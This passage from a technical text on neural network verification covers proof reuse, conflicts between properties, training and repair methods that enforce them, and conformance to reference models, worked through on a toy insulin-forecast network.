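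In their experiments, Elsaleh and colleagues changed only the input region. One task was to find how far an image of a handwritten digit could change before a network might label it differently. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-times speed-up, and the verifier solved 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit instead of 160. On a spacecraft docking problem, where the verifier split difficult regions in half, the speed-up was 1.92 times. In a third task, which looked for the pixels that determine a label, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse.

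### Proof templates

Many collections of input regions aren't nested, but a proof template can still help because inputs that are far apart may lead to similar values inside the network. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) introduced proof templates. A template is a set of values at one hidden layer, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The verifier first proves that every point in the box leads to an acceptable output. For each new input region, it then calculates bounds up to that layer. If those bounds fit inside the box, the property holds for that region and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

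For the example network, let a = ReLU(g − i) and b = ReLU(i − 0.5), so that y = a + 0.4b, and take the property y ≤ 0.5. The box with a from 0 to 0.4 and b from 0 to 0.25 is a valid template, because y is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 inside it. Two regions with no inputs in common both fit:

- If g is between 0.6 and 0.8 and i is between 0.4 and 0.5, then a is between 0.1 and 0.4 and b is 0.
- If g is between 0.1 and 0.3 and i is between 0.6 and 0.7, then a is 0 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2.

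This proof covers only one output condition. If the limit on y falls to 0.4, the template is no longer valid because it allows an output of 0.5. Both regions still satisfy the new limit, with outputs of at most 0.4 and 0.08. But the smallest box that contains both has a up to 0.4 and b up to 0.2, which allows an output of 0.48, so no single box can cover both regions and satisfy the limit. A new condition needs a new certificate, and perhaps new templates, unless the old condition already implies it.

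Fischer and colleagues tested templates on image classifiers, checking that the label stays the same. In one test, an attacker could change any block of 2 × 2 pixels in an image of a digit. The block has 729 possible positions, each a separate input region. The template came from a different kind of region, in which every pixel could change slightly. It matched 94.1 per cent of the blocks and roughly halved the time per image, from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Using four templates raised the match rate only to 95 per cent and took 3.49 seconds, longer than using none. Checks ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast across their tests with such blocks, and 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast for combined changes in rotation, contrast and brightness.

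### When templates match

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues examined whether such results hold more widely. They trained networks with seven layers of 200 neurons in six ways on each of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For 100 images per network, they generated many related queries by changing 1 to 30 random pixels, changing a small block, or, for the digits, altering rotation, contrast and brightness. They measured how often one template matched at each layer.

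To explain the results, Das and colleagues introduced a measure called jointly stable neurons. A ReLU is stable for a query if its input range doesn't cross zero, so it is always active or always inactive. For a threshold p, the measure is the fraction of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries.

For example, suppose ten queries each leave five of a layer's 200 neurons unstable, with no overlap between queries. Every neuron is stable in at least nine of the ten queries, so the measure is 100 per cent at p = 0.9. Only 150 neurons are stable in all ten, so it falls to 75 per cent at p = 1. A template that covers all ten queries has to allow for 50 unstable neurons, compared with five for each query alone. Each unstable neuron loosens the bounds in later layers, so a template with many of them will probably be too loose to prove anything.

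Match rates varied from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. They were higher in later layers, and generally higher for networks trained to be easy to verify. Among those networks, the rate at the second layer for digits was roughly 80 per cent with one training method and below 60 per cent with another. More joint stability usually meant more matches, but in some of the networks for colour photographs, the early layers had high joint stability and few matches. Having the same stable neurons does not produce a match if the neurons' ranges are too different to fit in one box.

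### When templates save time

A match in a late layer saves little, because the verifier has already done most of the work. Das and colleagues estimate the speed-up over a verifier without templates as

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the templates, m is the number of templates, r is the number of queries and ρ is the fraction of queries that match. The time to process one layer is ν, the time to compare a query with one template is η, and λ measures how expensive a template is to create. (This λ is unrelated to the slopes above.) The two terms with m are the overhead, as a fraction of the time needed without templates, and the last term is the saving.

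Suppose a network has seven layers, the templates are at layer 3, and half the queries match. The saving is 0.5 × 4/7, or about 0.286. Without overhead, the speed-up is 1/(1 − 0.286) = 1.4. With an overhead of 0.3, it falls to 1/(1.3 − 0.286), or about 0.99, a slight slowdown. At least 52.5 per cent of the queries would have to match to avoid a slowdown at that overhead.

The study's timings suggest that the overhead is usually smaller than this. Das and colleagues ran 750,000 queries on each of twelve networks, using two ways of generating queries and two kinds of bounds, which gave 48 comparisons. They first tried the existing strategy, which always places one template at layers 2 and 3. When no queries matched, this strategy ran at 0.86 to 0.92 times the speed of a verifier without templates, so the overhead was about 9 to 16 per cent. At best, the strategy was 1.91 times as fast as that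 verifier.

Their own tool, FastCert, tests templates on 200 sample queries per image. It then chooses which layers get templates and how many, or uses none if the formula predicts no benefit. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing strategy. Compared with using no templates, it was about 1.24 times as fast on average across 48 results, which ranged from 0.96 to 2.10. Where templates didn't help, it was only 1.6 per cent slower on average than a verifier without them.

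These results all concern small changes to a single image, with the same label required each time. They show that reuse can be worthwhile for thousands of similar queries, but not how much time an engineer would save when checking twenty different properties of a glucose model.

### Properties that compare several runs

Checking the insulin law requires two copies of the network, but not necessarily twice the computation. If both copies take inputs from the same region, each hidden neuron has the same range in both, so a verifier can calculate the ranges once. It can also reuse the list of activation patterns, but it then has to examine pairs of patterns, one for each copy. A network with 1,250 feasible patterns would have about 1.56 million pairs.

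The relation between the copies has to be calculated separately. The example network's exact reachable set is 0 to 1, which implies only that the two outputs differ by at most 1. In the second section, approximate linear bounds on the difference itself gave a tighter limit of 0.6. For dose increases of up to 0.1, the true maximum rise is 0.04.

Box templates have the same weakness, which makes them almost useless for the insulin law. A box lets the hidden values of the two copies vary independently. If the forecast ranges from 0.2 to 0.3 over a region, any box covering that region also allows the first copy to output 0.2 and the second 0.3, which looks like a violation. The check would pass only where the forecast is constant. Shapes that record how neurons vary together could avoid this, but Fischer and colleagues consider it too slow to check whether one such shape fits inside another.

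The checks for all seven dose positions of a glucose network can also share computation, although their input regions differ. Ranges for the hidden neurons calculated with all seven doses between 0 and 5 units would be valid for every check, but probably looser than ranges calculated for each region separately.

If a property compares two networks, such as an original and a compressed version, the ranges computed for one network's hidden neurons generally don't apply to the other's. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) presents a tool that sends the same specification to several verifiers. In its one test that compared the outputs of two networks, every verifier ran out of time.

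## Making a network satisfy several properties together

When an engineer changes a network to repair one property, the change can break another. In the example network, y = ReLU(g − i) + 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5), the weight 0.4 makes the forecast rise with insulin. Changing it to −0.4 fixes this, because neither term can then rise with i. But at g = 0 and i = 1 the forecast is now −0.2, which violates y ≥ 0, a property the original network satisfied. An engineer who reran only the failed check would not notice the new violation.

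The insulin law requires this weight, w, to be at most 0, because the forecast changes by w per unit of insulin when glucose is low and the dose is above 0.5. The property y ≥ 0 requires w ≥ 0, because the forecast at g = 0 and i = 1 is 0.5w. Only w = 0 satisfies both. An engineer who repairs one property at a time could alternate between negative and positive weights without ever trying w = 0.

The changed weight has no effect at doses up to 0.5, so anything already proved about those doses still holds, but properties that cover larger doses need a new check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) requires a patch to be small enough that the rest of the safety case remains valid, and measures its size by the number of changed weights. That number is an imperfect guide, since changing a single weight was enough to violate y ≥ 0.

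### Contradictions, limited architectures and lost accuracy

Some properties contradict each other, so no network can satisfy them all. Suppose that at g = 0.5 an engineer requires y ≤ 0.2 without insulin and y ≥ 0.3 at the maximum dose, and also requires the insulin law. A network can satisfy any two of these requirements but not all three, because the first two force the forecast to be higher at the maximum dose than without insulin, which violates the insulin law. The engineer therefore has to correct the specification.

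Other properties conflict only within a given architecture. Suppose the forecast must actually fall, and not just stay level, whenever a dose above 0.5 increases. If the engineer can change only w, this requires w < 0 and conflicts with y ≥ 0. Adding a constant of 0.2 to the output resolves the conflict, but the forecast then reaches 1.2 at g = 1 and i = 0, which breaks y ≤ 1. The network

y = 0.2 + 0.8·ReLU(g − i) − 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5)

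satisfies all three properties.

Satisfying every property may also require a network to fit the data less well. Suppose a patient's record has g = 0.2, i = 0.9 and a later reading of 0.16. The original network predicts 0.16, while the network with w = 0 predicts zero. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) treats satisfying the specification as the primary goal of repair and good performance as secondary. The loss of fit can be small, as with the sign-constrained glucose network.

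### Penalties during training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures prediction error. The most flexible way to include properties is to add a penalty for violating them. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, use the loss

λ × (prediction error) + (1 − λ) × (largest penalty in the input region)

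where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For each training example, the program searches the region for the input with the largest penalty, by following the slope of the penalty uphill. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

A differentiable logic turns the property into a penalty. In DL2, one such logic, the requirement t ≤ u becomes max(0, t − u), which is zero when the requirement holds. Penalties for requirements joined by "and" should be added, because the sum is zero only if both are zero. Penalties for requirements joined by "or" should be multiplied, because the product is zero if either is zero. The paper's table swaps these two operations. Another logic, Gödel logic, scores an "and" by its least satisfied part, like the minimum layer described earlier, so improving any property except the worst one doesn't improve the score during training.

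A penalty increases the loss when the network violates a property, but it doesn't rule violations out. Suppose the prediction error of the example network is (w − 0.4)², which is lowest at w = 0.4. For dose increases of up to 0.1, the largest violation of the insulin law is 0.1w. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at w = 0.35, so the penalty reduces the largest violation only from 0.04 to 0.035. The penalty brings w down to zero only if λ is 1/9 or less.

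The framework can express any output condition built by combining comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Input regions are more restricted. Each input needs fixed limits, so the framework does not allow a region such as "doses no larger than g".

Flinkow and colleagues tested four properties on a network that steers a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. If the drone is far above its intended path, the output must be at least 0.187, which pitches the drone down. If the drone is just above the path, moving fast and already pitching down quickly, the output must be at most 0.187. The other two properties keep the output moderate when the drone is near the path and limit how sharply the output can change.

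After ordinary training, the network satisfied the first property on 34 per cent of deliberately difficult inputs and the other three properties on none. Penalties raised these figures to between 94 and 98 per cent when the best logic was used for each property, but the typical prediction error rose from 0.0004 to between 0.0007 and 0.0022, for an output that ranges only from 0.181 to 0.193. These percentages come from searches for violations, so they are not proofs.

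The study reports a different error for each property, which suggests a separate network for each. It gives no result for one network trained on all four. The properties don't contradict each other, because a controller that always outputs 0.187 satisfies all of them. But that controller would ignore the drone's position, so the difficulty is satisfying the properties while still steering well.

### Output layers that enforce properties

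A final layer can make violations impossible by transforming whatever the rest of the network produces. Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, build such layers from a function that is never negative, such as ReLU or its smooth version, softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). To enforce y ≥ b, the layer applies this function to the raw output r and adds b. To keep y between a and b, it computes

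y = b − softplus(k − softplus(r)), with k = log(e^(b − a) − 1).

The constant k ensures that the amount subtracted from b never exceeds b − a. With limits of 0 and 1, a raw output of 0 becomes about 0.38.

For requirements joined by "or", the layer has one branch per alternative. If y must be at least 2 or at most −2, one branch produces only values of 2 or more and the other only values of −2 or less. The network learns which branch to use, and the output satisfies the requirement with either one.

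These layers can express any combination of linear conditions on the outputs but, as *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) points out, not a condition that depends on the input. That excludes the parked-car property. The number of branches can also grow exponentially, as can DNNV's lists of alternatives.

The layer also cannot enforce the insulin law, because it processes only one output at a time. But a suitable layer can preserve the law if the rest of the network satisfies it. Applying ReLU to the output of the network with w = −0.4 replaces −0.2 with zero, and the insulin law still holds because ReLU never reverses the direction of a change. The formula with softplus also increases with r, so an engineer could combine it with sign-constrained weights to guarantee both limits on y and the insulin law.

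Hoernle and colleagues use a layer that guarantees by construction that every output satisfies the constraints, at least in exact arithmetic. They don't find that this has to reduce accuracy. On a synthetic task where the data lay inside known rectangles, their network fitted new data better than networks without the layer. They also report that building in knowledge of which image categories belong together improved the classification of broad groups such as trees. The constraints in both tasks were true of the data, so enforcing them ruled out only wrong answers.

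Many other methods handle only rules about labels. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) surveys them. It gives the example of a rule that anything labelled a shark must also be labelled a fish and not a trout. Some of these methods use a constraint layer to guarantee that the rules hold, while others only penalize violations.

### Training with a constraint solver

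DeepSaDe, the method of Goyal and colleagues, can guarantee properties that depend on the input. It leaves the last layer to a constraint solver and trains the earlier layers in the usual way. For each batch of training examples, the program works as follows:

1. It uses interval bounds to limit the values that can reach the last layer. The properties then become conditions on that layer's weights.
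2. It tries several steps in the direction that reduces the prediction error, and takes the longest one that satisfies every property.
3. If no step does, the solver searches among nearby weights. It must satisfy every property and tries to predict as many training examples as possible to within a chosen error. If it finds nothing, the program tries another direction.
4. The program saves the network if it is the most accurate so far on separate validation data.
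5. It adjusts the earlier layers. This can break the properties, so the program never saves a network at this point.

The properties have the form "if the input satisfies P, the output must satisfy C". The network copies the inputs mentioned in P directly to the last layer so that the solver can use them. In principle, the method accepts any property the solver can handle, but the interval bounds make it stricter than necessary. It would reject the original example network for y ≤ 1, because the bounds allow an output of 1.2. It is also poorly suited to the insulin law, because interval bounds don't capture how the two copies of the network are related.

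Goyal and colleagues compared DeepSaDe with penalty training on three tasks where a verifier could search for counterexamples. The household task has two properties, which limit a family's predicted total spending and its predicted spending on going out. In the loan task, the network must reject applicants with a low salary and no credit history, and in the music task, it must classify every Beatles song as rock or pop. The last column gives the share of records with a counterexample nearby.

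| Task | Training | Predictions that satisfy the properties | Accuracy or error | Records with a nearby counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | DeepSaDe | 100% | error 38.4 | 0% |
| Household | Penalty | 93.5% | error 30.5 | 97% |
| Loans | DeepSaDe | 100% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Loans | Penalty | 100% | 80.2% | 0.2% |
| Music | DeepSaDe | 100% | 80.1% | 0% |
| Music | Penalty | 99.97% | 82.5% | 42% |

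On the music task, the penalty-trained network broke the rule in only 0.03 per cent of its test predictions, but the verifier found violations close to 42 per cent of the songs, so a low violation rate on test data can be misleading. Accuracy differed little on the loan and music tasks, but the guarantee increased the error on the household task by about a quarter. The comparison leaves out records whose true values violate the properties. Including them would probably have made DeepSaDe look worse, because it can never predict those values correctly.

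DeepSaDe took about 28 hours to train on the household task, compared with 4 minutes for the penalty method. On a harder task, the network had to read four handwritten digits and give answers that add up to more than 10. DeepSaDe got all four digits right in 6.6 per cent of cases. An unconstrained network did so in 23.9 per cent but broke the sum rule in 12 per cent.

### Several kinds of robustness

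Researchers have studied conflicts between properties most closely for image classifiers, where a network that resists one kind of change may not resist another. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, consider three kinds, each with its own limit:

- **l∞** limits the change to each colour value, so every value in the image can change slightly.
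- **l₂** limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- **l₁** limits the sum of the absolute changes, so one value can change a lot if the others stay the same.

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each network, the table gives the percentage of unchanged test images classified correctly and the percentage of test images for which the correct label is certified under every permitted change.

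| Training | No change | l∞ | l₂ | l₁ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For l∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| For l₂ only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| For l∞, then fine-tuned for both | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| For both from the start | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |

Fine-tuning raised the l₂ result from 6.0 to 30.8 per cent but lowered the l∞ result from 36.3 to 30.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found the l∞ drop because they certified both properties after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on unchanged images by almost 12 percentage points.

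The last column depends on whether the same images pass every test. If 30 per cent of images pass one test and 30 per cent pass another, anywhere from none to 30 per cent could pass both. During fine-tuning, the program therefore takes the images that already pass under l∞ and makes their margins under the two kinds of change more similar. In the fine-tuned network, almost every image that passes the l∞ or l₂ test passes all three, but about one in six of those that pass the l₁ test fails another. This technique isn't always the best choice. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, training half of each batch for l∞ and half for l₂ resulted in 23.5 per cent of images passing all three tests, compared with 16.6 per cent for fine-tuning.

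### Repairs that keep earlier guarantees

An engineer can change a network's behaviour only where it fails, instead of retraining the whole network. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes REASSURE, which adds a small patch network for each faulty region. The patch's effect fades quickly outside its region, and a new patch is guaranteed not to make a previously patched region incorrect. This guarantee covers only the specification used for the repair, so a patch for the insulin law could still violate y ≥ 0 inside its own region if the engineer left y ≥ 0 out of the specification. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) avoids this problem by defining repair as producing a network that satisfies every property in a set.

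Local repairs can also conflict with each other when a network controls a machine, because an action may cause a failure many steps later. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. In one task, a car must not hit the car in front. If the verifier finds a possible collision, the repair program searches for safer actions, and goes back a step if it is already too late to brake.

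Repairs for two different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs while staying close to the original controller. The program then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect, rechecking any safety results that may no longer hold.

After repair, all five car controllers passed verification, with a proof that covers unlimited time. The program changed about 13 per cent of the cells, or 8 per cent when it was given in advance the states from which a collision was unavoidable. The average reward, which measures performance on the task, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When Kresse and colleagues instead fine-tuned networks without a verifier, none was completely safe even in simulated tests. However, each task has only one safety requirement. The car should also accelerate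 comfortably, but the proof doesn't cover this.

New requirements can also arise after a controller is in use, for example when someone places a new obstacle in a robot's path. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares local repair with retraining the controller and its safety certificate from scratch to handle both old and new obstacles. In one test, local repair took 68 seconds and full retraining took 1,516. Two of the 68 seconds were spent calculating the sets of states at which the system switches between the original and repaired parts. The proof for the whole system depends on these sets.

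## Using a reference model in place of a list of properties

Training and repair can enforce only the properties that someone has written down. Sridhar and colleagues propose using a trusted model of the system instead of writing most of them down. In the unicycle model, a standard set of equations for a moving vehicle, a car at speed zero stays where it is, and a moving car can travel only in the direction it faces. A network that stays close to this model should roughly obey both laws, along with others that nobody thought to list.

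### Agreement within a tolerance

A network F conforms to a reference model M with tolerance τ if

|M(s) − F(s)| ≤ τ for every input s in the region.

This is a single property, and its margin is τ minus the difference between the two outputs. If the network has several outputs, the margin uses the largest difference. Using one tolerance for all of them can be awkward, because an error of 0.1 metres in a car's position is not comparable to an error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in its heading. An engineer would have to rescale the outputs first or give each its own tolerance.

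For the example network, y = ReLU(g − i) + 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5), let the reference be ReLU(g − i). The two differ by 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5), which is never negative and reaches 0.2 at i = 1. The network therefore conforms with τ = 0.2 but not with any smaller tolerance.

### Output limits from a model that can only be run

The method of Sridhar and colleagues needs only to run the reference model, so it also works for a simulator whose equations are unavailable. It builds a wrapper around the network as follows:

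1. The engineer collects inputs from recorded data and adds others from situations of special interest, such as a car at rest.
2. An algorithm called growing neural gas picks several hundred or a few thousand representative inputs, which the paper calls memories.
3. Each memory gets a cell, which contains all the inputs closer to it than to any other memory.
4. The program runs the reference model on sampled inputs in each cell and records the lowest and highest value of each output.
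5. When the network receives an input from a cell, the wrapper keeps its output between that cell's two limits.

The simplest wrapper clips the output, replacing any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. In their experiments, Sridhar and colleagues use a smooth version,

lower limit + σ(r) × (upper limit − lower limit),

where r is the network's raw output and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With limits of 0.5 and 0.7, a raw output of 0 becomes 0.6. The network trains with the wrapper in place, so it can learn which raw outputs give good predictions.

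The samples in a cell will usually miss the reference model's true extremes, but this does not invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the wrapped network outputs z. Since z lies between two values that the reference takes in the cell, a continuous reference must also take the value z somewhere in the cell. Let L be the reference's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Nowhere in the cell can the reference then differ from z by more than L times the cell's diameter, so the network conforms with

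τ = L × (diameter of the largest cell).

For ReLU(g − i), L is √2. A square cell with sides of 0.1 has a diameter of 0.1√2, so τ is 0.2. Covering the whole input region takes 100 such cells, and reducing τ to 0.02 would take 10,000. With n inputs, reducing τ tenfold on a grid takes 10ⁿ times as many cells. Memories help by concentrating the cells where the data are, but the guaranteed tolerance is still likely to be loose for a network with dozens of inputs.

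The guarantee also depends on knowing L. Samples can give a lower bound on L, but not an upper bound. If the reference jumps, as a simulated car's speed might in a collision, no finite L exists. Sridhar and colleagues note that if the reference's formula is known, interval arithmetic and similar methods can give much tighter limits.

### What the wrapper can do to accuracy

Sridhar and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that clipping can cause. If the unclipped network is within ε of the real system everywhere, the limit for the clipped network is

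2ε + α × (diameter of the largest cell),

where α in their proof is the network's own Lipschitz constant. They assume that the real system also conforms to the reference model.

However, this assumption is too weak for the stated limit. Suppose there is one input x between −1 and 1, the reference is ReLU(x), and each half of the range is one cell. The reference is always 0 in the left cell and goes from 0 to 1 in the right cell, so τ is 1. Suppose also that the real system always gives 0.5, which is within τ of the reference, and that the network has learned this perfectly. Both ε and α are then zero, so the formula gives an error limit of zero. But clipping changes every prediction in the left cell from 0.5 to 0.

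The clipped network and the real system are each within τ of the reference, so 2τ is a safe limit on the difference between them. If the real value always lies between its cell's limits, clipping cannot increase the error, because it only moves predictions toward the range that contains that value.

### A car, a pancreas and drones

Sridhar and colleagues tested the wrapper on data from three simulators. They compared it with ordinary training and with training that penalises disagreement with the reference. The last row of the table gives the reduction in a loss that measures this disagreement on the extra inputs.

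| | Car | Artificial pancreas | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Unicycle equations | Linear formula with negative insulin weights | Quadrotor equations |
| Extra inputs | Car at rest | Low glucose, few carbohydrates | Hovering |
| Training records | 15,000 | 18,750 | 15,000 |
| Memories | 500 to 2,500 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 800 to 2,000 |
| Reduction in disagreement | About 10,000 times on average, 1,000 times at worst | About 10 times | Up to a million times |

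Prediction error on the simulated data was similar for all three kinds of training, although the wrapper sometimes increased it slightly for the car. The wrapped car network learned in fewer than 300 training steps, compared with 12,000 for penalty training. The prediction errors were measured at sampled inputs and can be far smaller than the guaranteed tolerance.

The pancreas network takes ten past values each of glucose, insulin and meals, and forecasts glucose 25 minutes ahead. Sridhar and colleagues tested whether it satisfies the insulin law by raising the insulin in test records by a random amount between 0.6 and 1.0. The table shows how much the forecast wrongly rose. The paper gives no units, so the rows can only be compared with each other.

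| Training | Largest rise | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Penalty | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Wrapper, 1,000 memories | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Wrapper, 1,500 memories | 0.20 | 0.0027 |
| Wrapper, 2,000 memories | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

The wrapper nearly eliminated the average violation, but some violations remained even though the reference itself always obeys the law.

The experiments only partly support the idea that a reference model replaces a list of properties. For the pancreas, the researchers trained the reference themselves and forced its insulin weights to be negative, so someone still had to think of the insulin law. In all three cases, they also chose extra inputs from situations they already considered important. If nobody had thought of parked cars, there might have been few memories near speed zero. The cells there would then have been large, and their limits could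 have allowed a parked car to move.

### Which properties carry over

If the reference's output stays within certain limits, the network's output stays within those limits widened by τ. The reference ReLU(g − i) stays between 0 and 1, so a network within 0.2 of it stays between −0.2 and 1.2. The example network also stays between 0 and 1, but its agreement with the reference doesn't prove this. An engineer who wanted to guarantee y ≤ 1 through the reference alone would need a reference that never exceeds 0.8.

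Monotonicity has twice the slack, because it compares two outputs and each can be wrong by τ. Let a be an input and b the same input with more insulin. If the reference M never rises with insulin, then

F(b) − F(a) ≤ (M(b) + τ) − (M(a) − τ) = M(b) − M(a) + 2τ ≤ 2τ.

A monotone reference therefore guarantees only that extra insulin never raises the network's forecast by more than 2τ. In the example network, extra insulin does sometimes raise the forecast, which breaks the insulin law, even though the reference is monotone and the two forecasts never differ by more than 0.2.

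In general, the bound of 2τ on the rise cannot be tightened. If we add 0.1 to the reference, making it ReLU(g − i) + 0.1, the difference between the network and the reference runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so the tolerance τ falls to 0.1 and the permitted rise to 0.2. At g = 0.2, raising the dose from 0.5 to 1 raises the network's forecast from 0 to 0.2, the full rise permitted.

This limit is no lower for small dose increases. For increases of up to 0.1, the example network's forecast rises by at most 0.04, but agreement with the shifted reference still guarantees only a bound of 0.2. This is because the tolerance restricts the size of the difference between network and reference, not how quickly that difference changes.

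The network's forecast is guaranteed to fall only when the reference falls by more than 2τ. With g = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, raising the dose from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the reference by 0.5, so the forecast must fall by at least 0.3. The guarantee is weakest for doses that differ only slightly, and an artificial pancreas often has to choose between such doses.

For other properties, the slack depends on the state. Suppose a reference model of a pendulum never gains energy, and a network predicts the same height but an angular velocity that may differ by τ from the reference's prediction ω. The network's kinetic energy can then be too high by

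½ml²(2|ω|τ + τ²).

For a mass of 1 kilogram, a length of 1 metre and τ = 0.1 radians per second, this is 0.005 joules if ω is zero and 0.405 joules if ω is 4 radians per second.

### New violations at the borders between cells

Clipping can make a monotone network non-monotone, because the limits can jump where two cells meet. Suppose the reference is ReLU(g − i) and there are two memories, at g = 0.2, i = 0.4 and at g = 0.8, i = 0.6. The border between their cells is the line 3g + i = 2. The reference ranges from 0 to 2/3 in the first cell and from 0 to 1 in the second.

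A network that always forecasts 0.9 satisfies the insulin law. With g = 0.6 and a dose of 0.15, the input lies in the first cell, so clipping lowers the forecast to about 0.67. With a dose of 0.25, the input lies in the second cell and the forecast stays at 0.9. With clipping, the extra insulin therefore raises the forecast by about 0.23, even though the original network and the reference both satisfy the law and the limits are exact.

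The slanted border causes the problem. As the dose increases, the input crosses the border into a cell that also contains higher glucose readings, where the reference is higher. A grid of rectangular cells avoids this if the limits are exact, because the next cell covers the same glucose readings with larger doses, so neither of its limits can be higher. Clipping a monotone network with limits that never rise keeps it monotone. But with sampled limits, even a grid can fail, because the samples may miss the reference's highest values in one cell but not in the next.

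The wrapper also does not enforce the insulin law inside a cell, where the network's output can rise or fall between the limits. The small violations that remained in the pancreas test could have come from either source. An engineer who needs strict monotonicity still has to check the wrapped network for it.

### When the data contradict the reference

The tolerance also determines how far a network may depart from a mistaken reference. The patient record from the previous section has g = 0.2, i = 0.9 and a later reading of 0.16, but the reference ReLU(g − i) gives 0. With τ = 0.1, the forecast can't exceed 0.1, however many such records the training data contain. With τ = 0.2, the network can match the record, but extra insulin may then raise the forecast by up to 0.4. Correcting an error of size e in the reference requires a tolerance of at least e, and even a tolerance of exactly e weakens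 the guarantee of monotonicity, since extra insulin may then raise the forecast by up to 2e.

Adding memories to the wrapper worsens this conflict. As the cells shrink, their upper and lower limits move closer together, and the network eventually becomes a copy of the reference. Sridhar and colleagues present more memories as a way to reduce the prediction error, but that works only if the real system lies within the limits. If the reference is wrong, smaller cells leave the network less room to learn how the real system behaves.

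Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, account for errors in a model by keeping its equations but adding uncertainty to its starting state, inputs, state updates and outputs. The model then predicts a set of possible behaviours, and a linear program makes this set as small as possible while still covering every measured behaviour. Measurements that contradict the original equations widen the set, so an engineer can judge from its size how far to trust the model.

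Which properties carry over from the enlarged model to the real system depends on how closely the two must match. Lützow and colleagues compare three requirements:

- **Reachset conformance** requires the model's possible outputs at each time step to include every output the real system can give at that step. Limits on the output then carry over.
- **Trace conformance** requires the model to be able to reproduce every complete sequence of outputs. Properties of whole sequences then carry over as well.
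- **Simulation conformance** also requires the model to reproduce the sequence of internal states, so properties of those states carry over too.

They illustrate the difference with a pendulum at rest that a single disturbance moves to an angle of either a or −a. The next two readings are always equal. But reachset conformance checks each step separately, and both angles are possible at each step, so the sets also allow a followed by −a. It can therefore prove that the angle never exceeds a, but not that the two readings are equal.

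The uncertainty is guaranteed to cover only the measured behaviours. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) makes the same point about an earlier method. Lützow and colleagues add a limit on the probability that a new behaviour falls outside the model. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses such models to verify the safety of machines made of several parts.

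### Proving agreement instead of enforcing it

A verifier can also prove that a finished network stays close to a reference. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) do this for references with curved formulas, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. They divide the input region into boxes and replace the reference in each box with a linear formula plus a guaranteed limit on the error.

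The error shrinks as the boxes get smaller, as with the bounds on squares in the pendulum study. A verifier compares the network with the linear formula, allowing for this error. If it reports an input where the difference is greater than τ, the program runs the real formula at that input and splits the box if the report was a false alarm.

This method has handled systems with up to seven dimensions. Unlike the sampled wrapper, it needs guaranteed linear bounds on the reference, so sampling a closed simulator is not enough. But its proof doesn't depend on the size of the largest cell, and the tolerance can differ from box to box. Mathiesen and colleagues use the result in the opposite direction from Sridhar and colleagues. They analyse the network in place of the complicated reference and treat the difference between the two as a disturbance of at most τ. Anything they prove about the network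 under every such disturbance also holds for the reference.

If the reference is a controller, its designers can make it keep the system safe despite the allowed difference between its output and the network's. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the reference is a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step and tolerates errors up to a set limit. A network that stays within this limit has the same guarantees of safety and stability as the controller and runs much faster. In 15-second simulations from 100 random starting states, every error was below the limit of 3 and the system never violated a constraint.

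### Conformance between two controllers

The reference can also be another network. Engineers may retrain a controller when new data arrive, and would like to keep the safety proof for the old one. Habeeb and colleagues point out that it isn't enough for the two controllers to give similar outputs on identical inputs. After one step, the slightly different outputs have put the machine in slightly different states, so the controllers no longer receive the same input. The paper therefore calls two controllers K₁ and K₂ (L, ε)-conformant if

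‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

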